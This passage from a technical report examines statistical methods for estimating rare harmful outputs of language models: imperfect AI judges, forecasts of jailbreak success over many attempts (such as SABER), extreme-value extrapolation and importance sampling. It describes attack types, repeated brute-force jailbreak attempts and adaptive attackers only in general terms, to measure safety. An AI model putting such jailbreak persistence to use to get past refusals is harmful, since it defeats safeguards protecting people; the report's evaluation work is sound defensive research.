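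The judge in this example agrees with a perfect human labeler on 99% of outputs. Yet for a harm this rare, its 1,000 verdicts contain about as much information as 73 human labels, even if TPR and FPR are known exactly, because the random variation in its number of false flags is large compared with the number of harmful outputs. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only 0.07. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. To reach 0.4 at a harm rate of 0.1%, this judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

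TPR and FPR are not known exactly, and errors in FPR matter far more than errors in TPR. An error of 0.1 percentage points in FPR shifts the corrected harm rate by about 0.11 points, which is more than the harm rate itself. To measure an FPR of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, evaluators need human labels for about 9,900 harmless outputs. If those outputs came from the model under test, the judge would be unnecessary, because the human labels alone would estimate the model's harm rate with a standard error of 0.03 points.

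The best reply to this objection is that a team can measure a judge's error rates once and then use the judge on many models. That saves a lot of labeling if the error rates stay the same. They may change if a new model writes harmless answers in a style that the judge flags more often.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Arawjo gives an example in which six AI judges graded student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores agreed "substantially" with human ratings by the usual standard, but the uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), while the full set of human ratings showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After he corrected the judges' scores with 30 human ratings per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

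His correction, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels and adds a weighted difference between the judge's average on the large unlabeled set and its average on the labeled one. In simulations it kept false positives near the intended 5% when the labeled items were a random sample. For a rare harm, though, a common version can fail to use the judge's labels at all, because it calculates the weight from the covariance between human and judge labels. If the human-labeled sample contains no harmful outputs, that covariance is zero, so the weight is zero and the estimate is too. With 300 human labels and a harm rate of 0.1%, this happens in 74% of tests, however many outputs the judge has labeled.

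### Constrained maximum likelihood

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in exchange for less variance. They combine a small set of outputs that have both human and judge labels with a large set that has only judge labels. Their method finds the harm rate, TPR and FPR that together make all the labels most probable, with TPR and FPR restricted to 75% credible intervals calculated from the small set. The harm rate is restricted to between 0 and 1, so the estimate is never negative.

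These limits work somewhat like a prior on the judge. If they are wrong, the bias remains as the evaluator collects more data, while the reduction in variance gets smaller. Shen and colleagues show that the method is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce. They also show that, at a harm rate of p, a small error in the assumed FPR matters (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in TPR. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it matters 999 times as much.

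On two real data sets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model answers, the method had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than the main competing methods. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest competing method. The main simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%.

One further simulation used a rate of 1%, with 10,000 judge labels from an excellent judge (a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%). The results were poor:

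| Human labels | Average estimate | MSE of constrained method | MSE of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0% | 0.0148 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.0060 | 0.0001 |

The last column is the exact value of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 human labels, the constrained method's typical error was nearly 8 percentage points when the true rate was 1%, and its MSE was about 60 times that of counting the human labels. Since the average estimate was 1.8%, a small number of very high estimates probably caused most of the error. If the evaluator had known TPR and FPR exactly, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have had an MSE of about 0.000002 on the same 10,000 verdicts.

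Shen and colleagues warn that the method has trouble when the human-labeled set contains few harmful or few harmless examples. With 25 labels and a harm rate of 1%, there is a 78% chance that none is harmful. The credible interval for TPR then comes entirely from its uniform prior and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%. The method did better at a true rate of 2% with 100 human labels, where its MSE was 0.00014, somewhat lower than the 0.0002 for human labels alone. But results that change this much between 1% and 2% are a weak basis for using the method at 0.1%, a rate Shen and colleagues did not test.

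### The model behind the simulation

A simulation draws its data from a model that the researcher has chosen, and an estimator built on the same model has an advantage. The ten categories show how large this advantage can be. The beta distribution fitted to their counts gave an estimate of 5.1% for the tenth category, which had three harmful outputs in 30 trials. The counts are also consistent with a model in which 90% of categories have a harm rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 10%. Under that model, the estimate is 9.1%. A simulation based on either model would favor that model's estimate, and ten counts are too few to determine which model is right.

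The judge studies make similar assumptions. Shen and colleagues' basic method assumes that every output has the same TPR and FPR, and their version with separate groups lets these rates differ between groups but not within them. Prediction-powered inference requires outputs to be chosen at random for human labeling, and Arawjo found that it performs worse when they are not.

Both also tested their methods on real data, by drawing small samples from a large data set and treating the full set as the truth. This avoids the need for an invented distribution, but the samples still come from the same prompts as the full set. It also helps little with very rare harms, because the full set may contain only a few examples of them.

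Simulations are therefore better for ruling methods out than for confirming them. The bootstrap interval fails even on independent trials with perfect labels, so it is unlikely to do better on messier data. A method that succeeds on data simulated from its own assumptions may still fail on real data, which may not satisfy them. This matters most when the estimate extrapolates beyond the observed range, as when a beta-binomial model fitted to a few attempts per prompt is used to predict the result of thousands.

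## Experiments with held-out samples: predicting more attempts than were tested

Safety testers make a limited number of attempts at each harmful request, but an attacker can keep trying. Researchers can check forecasts of the results of further attempts on real models. They make about 10,000 attempts at each request, apply a forecasting method to a small part of the results, and compare the forecast with the full record.

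They forecast ASR@N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. In research on code and mathematics, the same measure is applied to correct answers and called pass@k. To match that literature, this section writes k instead of N. It uses n for the number of attempts actually made at each request and c for the number of harmful outputs among those n.

### The unbiased estimate

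For one request, the unbiased estimate of ASR@k is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain no harmful output. Suppose one of 100 attempts is harmful and the evaluator wants ASR@10. A tenth of all sets of ten include the harmful attempt, so the estimate is 10%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) popularized the formula, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Any single set of k attempts gives an unbiased estimate, 1 if it contains a harmful output and 0 if it does not, and averaging over all the sets keeps the estimate unbiased. The same kind of averaging turned the lazy estimate, which used half the trials, into the raw rate.

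A simpler method plugs the raw rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 9.6% in this example. This estimate is biased low because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The bias is large when k is close to n. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator makes 100 attempts, the true ASR@100 is 63%, but the plug-in estimates average 47%.

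For this single request, though, the plug-in estimate has the lower mean squared error (MSE), 0.166 against 0.232, with rates written as fractions. When k equals n, the unbiased formula can return only 0% or 100%, so its estimates vary widely. The unbiased estimate does better when results are averaged over many requests, because averaging reduces this variation but not the plug-in estimate's bias. Over 100 requests like this one, the plug-in method has an MSE of 0.028 and the unbiased method 0.0023, about a twelfth as much. Benchmarks report averages over many requests, which is a good reason to use the unbiased formula whenever k is no larger than n.

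### Why the formula stops at n

No unbiased estimate exists when k is larger than n. The simplest case is predicting ASR@2 from one attempt at a request. The true ASR@2 is 2p − p², which is a curve. An estimate based on one attempt has only two possible values, one for a harmful output and one for a harmless one, so its average is a straight line in p and cannot match the curve at every p. For larger n and k, ASR@k is a polynomial in p of too high a degree, the same obstacle that ruled out an unbiased estimate of deployment risk. Walder and Karkhanis derive the limit from a theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1950.

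Testing more requests does not remove the limit. Suppose that half of all requests never succeed against model A and the other half succeed 2% of the time. Against model B, 80% of requests succeed 0.5% of the time and 20% succeed 3% of the time. Both models have an average success rate of 1% and the same variance across requests. If an evaluator makes two attempts at each request, the expected shares of requests with zero, one and two harmful outputs are therefore the same for both models, no matter how many requests the evaluator tests. But ASR@1000 is 50% for model A and 99.5% for model B.

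More attempts per request narrow the range of possible answers, by an amount that depends on the data. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) calculates this range for four combinations of models and sets of mathematics or coding problems, using a public record of 10,000 attempts per problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of still having no success after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range could shrink almost to a point. Readers therefore can't tell from a point forecast alone whether it
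 comes mostly from the assumed model, as it may when there are only a few attempts.

### An unbiased estimate of −999

For Poisson counts, an unbiased estimate does exist at any scale, but it is useless for large extrapolations. Let X be the number of harmful outputs in a test, λ its average over repeated tests, and a the size of the deployment relative to the test. The chance of no harmful output in the deployment is e^(−aλ). For any number s, the average of s^X is e^(λ(s − 1)), so setting s = 1 − a gives an unbiased estimate:

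(1 − a)^X

It is also the only unbiased estimator. When a = 1,000, the estimated probability is 1 if the test finds no harmful outputs, −999 if it finds one, and 998,001 if it finds two.

In the running example, a is 1,000 for a deployment of 300,000 requests, and the true chance of getting through it without harm is practically zero. Using the unbiased estimate, about three quarters of evaluators would report that a harmless deployment is certain, and most of the others would report a probability of −999. These errors average to zero over enough repetitions, but the estimate's standard deviation has about 65,000 digits. The informed prior from earlier models gives a biased estimate of 4% after no harmful outputs and 0.007% after one. Both are too high for this model, but an evaluator could act on them.

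The unbiased formula always gives a valid probability when the deployment is no larger than the test (a ≤ 1). Software testers have a similar rule of thumb. *STADS* (2018) treats the discoveries made by random testing like species found in a field survey, and advises testers not to forecast results for more additional inputs than they have already tried. It also cites a method that can forecast further, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. AI researchers often want forecasts for ten or a hundred times as many attempts as they tested.

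### How the lowest rates control the forecast

To predict results for more attempts than were tested, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary between requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which part of the distribution matters. For any one request, the chance of no success falls exponentially with more attempts. A request with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 37% chance of no success in 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of none in 1,000. Yet earlier experiments had found that the share of requests in a test set with no success after k attempts often falls much more slowly, as a power of k.

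This happens because requests with high rates succeed early, and after that the average depends on those with rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds. One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. It had no such tail of low rates, and attackers broke every request within the sampling budget.

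A beta distribution has the required shape. If rates follow Beta(α, β), where α is the number of imaginary harmful outputs (a in earlier sections), the surviving share falls roughly as k^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts cuts the surviving share by a factor of 3.2 if α = 0.5, but only 1.4 if α = 0.16. The forecast therefore depends heavily on α, just as the estimate after a clean test depends heavily on a. But here the evaluator can fit α to the results from all the requests, which is a form of partial pooling.

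### Beta-binomial fits against regression

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared three forecasting methods. Regression, the most common, estimates pass@k for every k up to n, fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales, and extends it. This method treats the points as independent, although they all come from the same attempts, and assumes that the power law holds even at small k. The second method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the raw rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the number in each bin. The third fits a beta-binomial model directly to the counts of successes and attempts.

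The data covered programming contests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts at each of about 100 to 200 items. Kazdan and colleagues gave each method a limited number of attempts and calculated the mean squared error of its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts. Regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before scoring. The binned fit avoided this but consistently predicted too few successes when the number of attempts was large. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

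Part of the advantage comes from how the beta-binomial method chose items, in addition to its better fit. It always tried the item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues say that the benefit of this step is hard to isolate on their real data, but they could measure it on simulated data with 64 items and an average of four attempts per item. When both methods spread their attempts evenly, the MSE at 1,000 attempts was 0.030 for the binned fit and 0.000017 for the beta-binomial fit. Choosing the items reduced the beta-binomial figure to 0.000006. However, the simulated rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the model was exactly right and most items were easy.

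Choosing which items get more attempts probably helps less in a safety test. Kazdan and colleagues found little or no advantage when most items are hard, because the method then spreads its attempts almost evenly. A well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request, so nearly every request is "hard" in this sense.

They also list unbiasedness among the strengths of fitting by maximum likelihood, but this holds only in the limit of unlimited data and only if rates follow a beta distribution. The forecasts are useful because their errors were small. No method could have produced unbiased forecasts beyond n attempts.

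### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method, SABER, on jailbreaks alone. They used 159 harmful requests with all twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request and drew 100 of them for the forecast.

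SABER's main version uses a direct measurement as far as the data allow and relies on the beta model only beyond that point. It takes ASR@n, the observed share of requests that succeeded at least once, and fits α to the counts. The forecast is

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted α was 0.37. If 75% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, the remaining 25% should shrink by a factor of 10^0.37, or 2.3, to 10.7% by 1,000 attempts. The forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is therefore 89.3%.

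The table gives the results under one of the judges and describes the attacks in general terms. The plug-in column uses the raw rate for each request.

| Attack | Model | True ASR@1000 | Plug-in | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned additions to the prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Learned additions to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random changes to the text | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
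| Random changes to the text | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewritten requests | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Rewritten requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all twelve combinations, the average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the plug-in method. (The 1.66 is the average of the individual results, but the paper's introduction gives 1.25.) With only ten attempts per request, SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% for one combination, while the plug-in method predicted 70.6%. The true value was 93.3%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. In three cases it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

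These are good forecasts, but the plug-in method is a weak baseline because it is well known to be biased low. SABER also tends to underestimate, which is the worse kind of error for a safety team. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave correcting it to future work.

None of the twelve combinations involved harm as rare as in the running example. The lowest true ASR@1000 was 72%, so every test had plenty of successes for fitting α. With a harm rate of 0.1% and 300 attempts in total, most tests would produce no harmful outputs, and the forecast for any number of attempts would then be zero.

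### More requests or more attempts

The running example gives each of the 300 trials a fresh prompt. This is the best design for estimating the average harm rate, but it is useless for forecasting ASR@k because one attempt per prompt gives no information about how the rates vary between prompts. Even if an evaluator knew that the average was exactly 0.1%, they could conclude only that ASR@1000 lies between 0.1% and 63%. Of the two models described at the start of the report, the one with all its harm in a few prompts is at the lower extreme, and the one with equal rates is at the upper extreme.

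Repeated attempts at the same few requests have the opposite weakness. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the variance of an average pass rate over M tasks as

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / M

Extra attempts reduce only the variance within tasks. To estimate performance beyond the particular tasks in the test, the evaluator also needs more tasks.

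A moderate number of attempts at many requests seems to work best. In simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The choice mattered less on the real jailbreak data, where 50 attempts at each of 159 requests gave an average error of 2.15 points and 200 attempts at each of 40 requests gave 2.27.

The forecast also needs an error range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a Bayesian analysis easily gives error bars for success within k attempts on one question, but that a score for a whole set of questions needs a hierarchical model. It leaves open how best to construct a conventional interval. Milletarì and Kundu have since derived the exact sampling variance of the unbiased formula, which applies when k is at most n. SABER gives intervals for k beyond n, but they allow only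 for random error in the fitted α, not for the chance that the rates do not follow a beta distribution.

### Requests that never succeed

The forecast depends most on the beta assumption near zero, where the assumption is weakest. Under any beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so ASR@k must approach 100% as k grows. In practice, a filter may block some requests every time. A hundred failed attempts cannot distinguish these requests from ones that succeed once in 10,000 attempts on average, because those also fail 100 times in a row 99% of the time.

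Suppose that 40% of requests have survived 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. The SABER formula predicts that 10% will survive 10,000 attempts, for an ASR of 90%. If all the survivors are unbreakable, the ASR stays at 60% and the forecast is too high. If the survivors have rates near 0.1% instead of spreading down towards zero, nearly all of them will be broken within 10,000 attempts and the forecast is too low.

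Feng and colleagues tested whether the beta model fitted their counts. It passed in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Forecasts for the two that failed were still within 2.3 points of the truth. This is reassuring for extrapolation by a factor of ten, but weaker evidence for a factor of 1,000, where requests that contributed almost nothing to the test would determine the result. A test of fit cannot help much with those requests, because it compares the model with counts the evaluator has already seen.

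One remedy is zero inflation, which adds a separate share of requests with a rate of exactly zero. If that share is π, ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) fitted priors to results from three sets of coding problems and used them to forecast pass@k from few samples. The extra term was particularly informative on data with many problems near zero. In a safety test the term is dangerous, because requests that have only been refused so far can be counted as requests that will never succeed. The data may fit almost equally well with π at zero or at 40%, so the evaluator would do better to report both forecasts than to choose one.

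Kazdan and colleagues note that 10,000 brute-force attempts are too few to measure rates below about one in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than these.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous the worst query will be among, say, 100,000 queries when the evaluator has tested 1,000. They use only the ten tested queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, rather than fitting the whole distribution, on the theory that the extreme values of many different distributions follow similar patterns.

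Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as queries become ten times rarer. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 10^−2.7, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. This example uses two points, but the actual method fits a line through the top ten values.

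The experiments mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of a specified harmful answer, rather than counting how often it appeared. This avoids the limit on counts because a single calculation gives the chance of that exact text, even if it is one in a billion. The method works only for wording that the researchers choose in advance, so it misses other answers with the same content.

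Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries for each forecast. They checked the worst-query forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and the forecasts of at least one harmful output against simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to the negative logarithms of all the queries' probabilities. Errors are in powers of ten.

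| Quantity forecast | Error from the top ten | Error from the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are rough, with an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Still, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The log-normal fit did badly because its shape depends mainly on ordinary queries, which are the great majority. Its forecasts of the share of queries above a set probability were off by a factor of about 10,000 and did not improve with more data. This lack of improvement may be partly because the researchers made forecasts only for behaviour too rare to expect in the test set, so they used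 the larger test sets to forecast rarer behaviour, which is harder to forecast.

The methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The top-ten method underestimated the true value only 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal fit, so it errs on the side of caution more often. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models to write attacks, the top-ten forecasts were slightly too high on average, and the bias grew the further they extrapolated. A developer might accept that bias in a warning system, but it would distort a comparison between models that needed different amounts of extrapolation.

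Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test, sampling 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten. Three quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that query's probability of producing a harmful output would exceed 50%. This test is closer to real use, but it requires finding at least ten queries with some harmful outputs, which may not be possible for the rarest harms.

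### Judges and attackers who adapt

A judge's false alarms accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a request that never produces a harmful output still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 attempts. The judge also determines the "true" ASR@1000 in these experiments, so a forecast can match it closely and still be wrong about how many requests produce harmful outputs. In the SABER data, random changes to the text drew harmful outputs from Llama-3.1-8B for 97.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. People could check the first flagged output for each request, which would take at most 159 checks per combination. If that flag were false, they would need to check later ones too.

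All of the forecasts from repeated attempts also assume that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier refusals to improve their next attempt. Such improvement may be hard to see in a short test. Suppose one attacker has a 0.1% chance on every attempt, while another's chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every 100 attempts. After 100 attempts, the first has broken 10% of requests and the second 13%. After 500, the first has broken 39% and the second 99%.

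Real deployments can also be safer than the forecast, because a company may block an account after repeated harmful requests. Neither effect appears in a record of independent attempts, however long it is. To include them, an evaluator can count each whole campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, and run the campaigns against the deployed system with its account controls on. This measures the right quantity, but campaigns take more resources to run than single attempts, so the evaluator must again estimate a rate from a small n.

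## Experiments with brute-force ground truth: very rare outputs

Researchers test estimates of much rarer harms on events whose probability they can measure by brute force, in some cases with billions of samples. Most of the methods tested make the rare event more common, then correct the estimate for that change. The best-known correction is exactly unbiased, so these experiments also test how useful unbiasedness is when harm is extremely rare.

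### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of an output x under the original model. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws n outputs from a substitute distribution g(x), under which harm is more common. Each harmful output then counts as f(x)/g(x) of a harmful output, and the estimated harm rate is

(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Each x turns up with probability g(x) and has a weight of f(x)/g(x), so on average it contributes f(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased for any n, provided that the substitute can produce every harmful output that the original can.

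Suppose the true harm rate is one in a million, and a good substitute makes every harmful output 100,000 times as common. About 30 of 300 samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate's standard deviation is 17% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 33 million samples for the same precision.

A poor substitute might make harmful outputs only ten times as common. In 99.7% of tests with 300 samples, the evaluator finds none and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the rest, the evaluator finds one harmful output with a weight of 0.1, which gives an estimate of 0.033%, 333 times too high. The estimates still average one in a million, the true rate. If the substitute mistakenly made harmful outputs 1,000 times rarer, finding one would give an estimated rate of 333%, although the estimator would still be unbiased.

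### A test bed with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The models always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness comes from the input. Each input is a string of tokens drawn independently from a list, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes the model output a target token, which stands in for a rare harmful output.

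The experiments ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each model and each of eight kinds of input, then usually targeted 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, direct sampling would produce a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ in only 0.65% of tests.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Two others extrapolate from activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce its output. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each of 65,536 recorded activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is unbiased only if the two parts are independent.

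The table gives the average Itakura-Saito loss. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so even the best methods here are rough.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to token scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
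| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. More samples reduce variance, so most of the remaining error was bias from the independence assumption.

They remain interested in activation methods because a search for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately.

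### A correction learned from the answers

The losses in the table do not describe the raw estimates. Many of those were zero, which makes Itakura-Saito loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first passed each estimate x through the formula

x → ax^c + b

They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and kind of input, and scored each token with a fit learned from the other tokens. The normal-distribution baseline had a similar fit.

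This correction is biased and works much like shrinkage. The constant b turns every zero into a positive number, and if c is less than 1, the formula pulls very high and very low estimates closer together. But the correction's reference value comes from the true probabilities of up to 255 other tokens, which an evaluator would not have. The top row of the table shows the extreme case, where the fit does not use the estimates and gives every token the same value.

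An evaluator could perhaps learn the fit from much more common outputs, whose rates direct sampling can measure, but the resulting value of b would probably be far too high for the rarest tokens, for which b matters most. Wu and Hilton tuned their importance-sampling settings on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu ran the same test without the fit. The importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. To score these estimates, they needed a loss that is finite at zero but still compares errors as ratios. For a true probability p and a reported value x, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

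∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = x

The loss adds up penalties over small steps from the true probability p to the reported probability x. The penalty at each point t is its distance from p divided by (t + ε)^α. When α is positive, the steps near zero add the most, so a higher α penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when x is zero. Before averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that it depends almost entirely on the ratio of x to p. They can also give extra weight to the rarest tokens.

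With α = 0 and ε = 0, the loss before this weighting is half the squared error, and with α = 2 and ε = 0 it is exactly Itakura-Saito loss. At α = 1.5, estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor cost the same. These are the weighted losses when ε is negligible:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
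| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

With the ε used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gets a penalty of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. That seems reasonable, since zero is a much worse estimate of the larger probability. But the penalty depends on ε, so the scores of methods that often return zero also depend on it.

### Why the ranking reverses

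Parulekar and Liu also introduced an activation method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the roughly 40% that come closest to producing the target token, and then copies and varies these to get back to 2,000. If this takes 23 rounds before the remaining activations produce the token, the estimate is about 0.4²³, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The variations come from a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate is biased if that distribution is wrong.

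The table gives the average losses without any fit to known answers.

| Method | α = 1.5, one layer | α = 1.5, two layers | α = 1.5, four layers | α = 2, one layer | α = 2, two layers | α = 2, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, joint | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
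| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling now ranks worst instead of best, probably mainly because nothing replaces its estimates of zero anymore. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results. An evaluator without known answers would have to use the raw estimates, so this ranking is more relevant to safety testing than the earlier one.

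The two activation methods swap ranks when α rises from 1.5 to 2. QLD usually overestimates, while GA-AMLS is closer to the true value on average but more scattered, with some estimates thousands of times too low. At α = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low carries the same penalty as about 170 estimates that are 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates can determine the average. Even QLD's scores of 2,017 and 857 come almost entirely from the hexadecimal inputs.

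Both losses are proper, so they differ only in how they penalize errors, and both methods make large errors. The reversal supports Parulekar and Liu's advice to consider an overestimating method for audits of catastrophic risk, but nobody chose QLD's overestimation as a safety margin. It grows as the token gets rarer, so a reader cannot tell how far a given estimate exceeds the true probability.

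Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. Each method therefore makes nearly the same error on a given token every time. GA-AMLS has a low average bias only because its errors for different tokens partly cancel. A team worried about one particular output would not benefit from that cancellation or from running the method again.

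### Sampling whole responses

Safety teams care about whole responses rather than single tokens. Angell and colleagues fixed the request and estimated how often the model's random responses to it were harmful. They drew 1,000 responses per request from a less safe variant of the same model and reweighted them using importance sampling. They then compared the results with 10,000 responses from the original model.

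The estimates generally agreed with the direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate harm rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas direct sampling with the same number would find no harmful outputs 95% of the time. In further tests on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), the method's advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

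A more dangerous variant produces more harmful responses, but it is not always a better substitute. If its harmful responses differ from the ones the original model would give, the weights become very uneven and the variance rises. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to select the variant they expected to match the original model's harmful responses most closely.

Some of the estimates are far too low to check. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated harm rate was 5 × 10⁻¹². That may be right, or the variant may have missed the harmful responses that Phi-4 is most likely to give. One of 25 ordinary paraphrases of the request had an estimated rate of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. So even a perfect estimate for one wording would be a poor guide to the average harm rate over the ways people might phrase the request.

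Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a less safe variant. Their method starts many responses and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies those that look more likely to end in harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' weights to compensate.

Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 1%, and two look more likely than the rest to become harmful. The method might continue with 50 copies of those two, at 0.04% each, and 50 of the others, at 1.96% each. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that turn out to be harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased even if the signal used to pick likely responses is useless. A bad signal can still raise the variance, because a harmful response that the signal missed now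 adds nearly 2% instead of 1%. The weights always add up to 100%, so the estimate can never exceed 100%, whereas an importance-sampling estimate can. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient than direct sampling.

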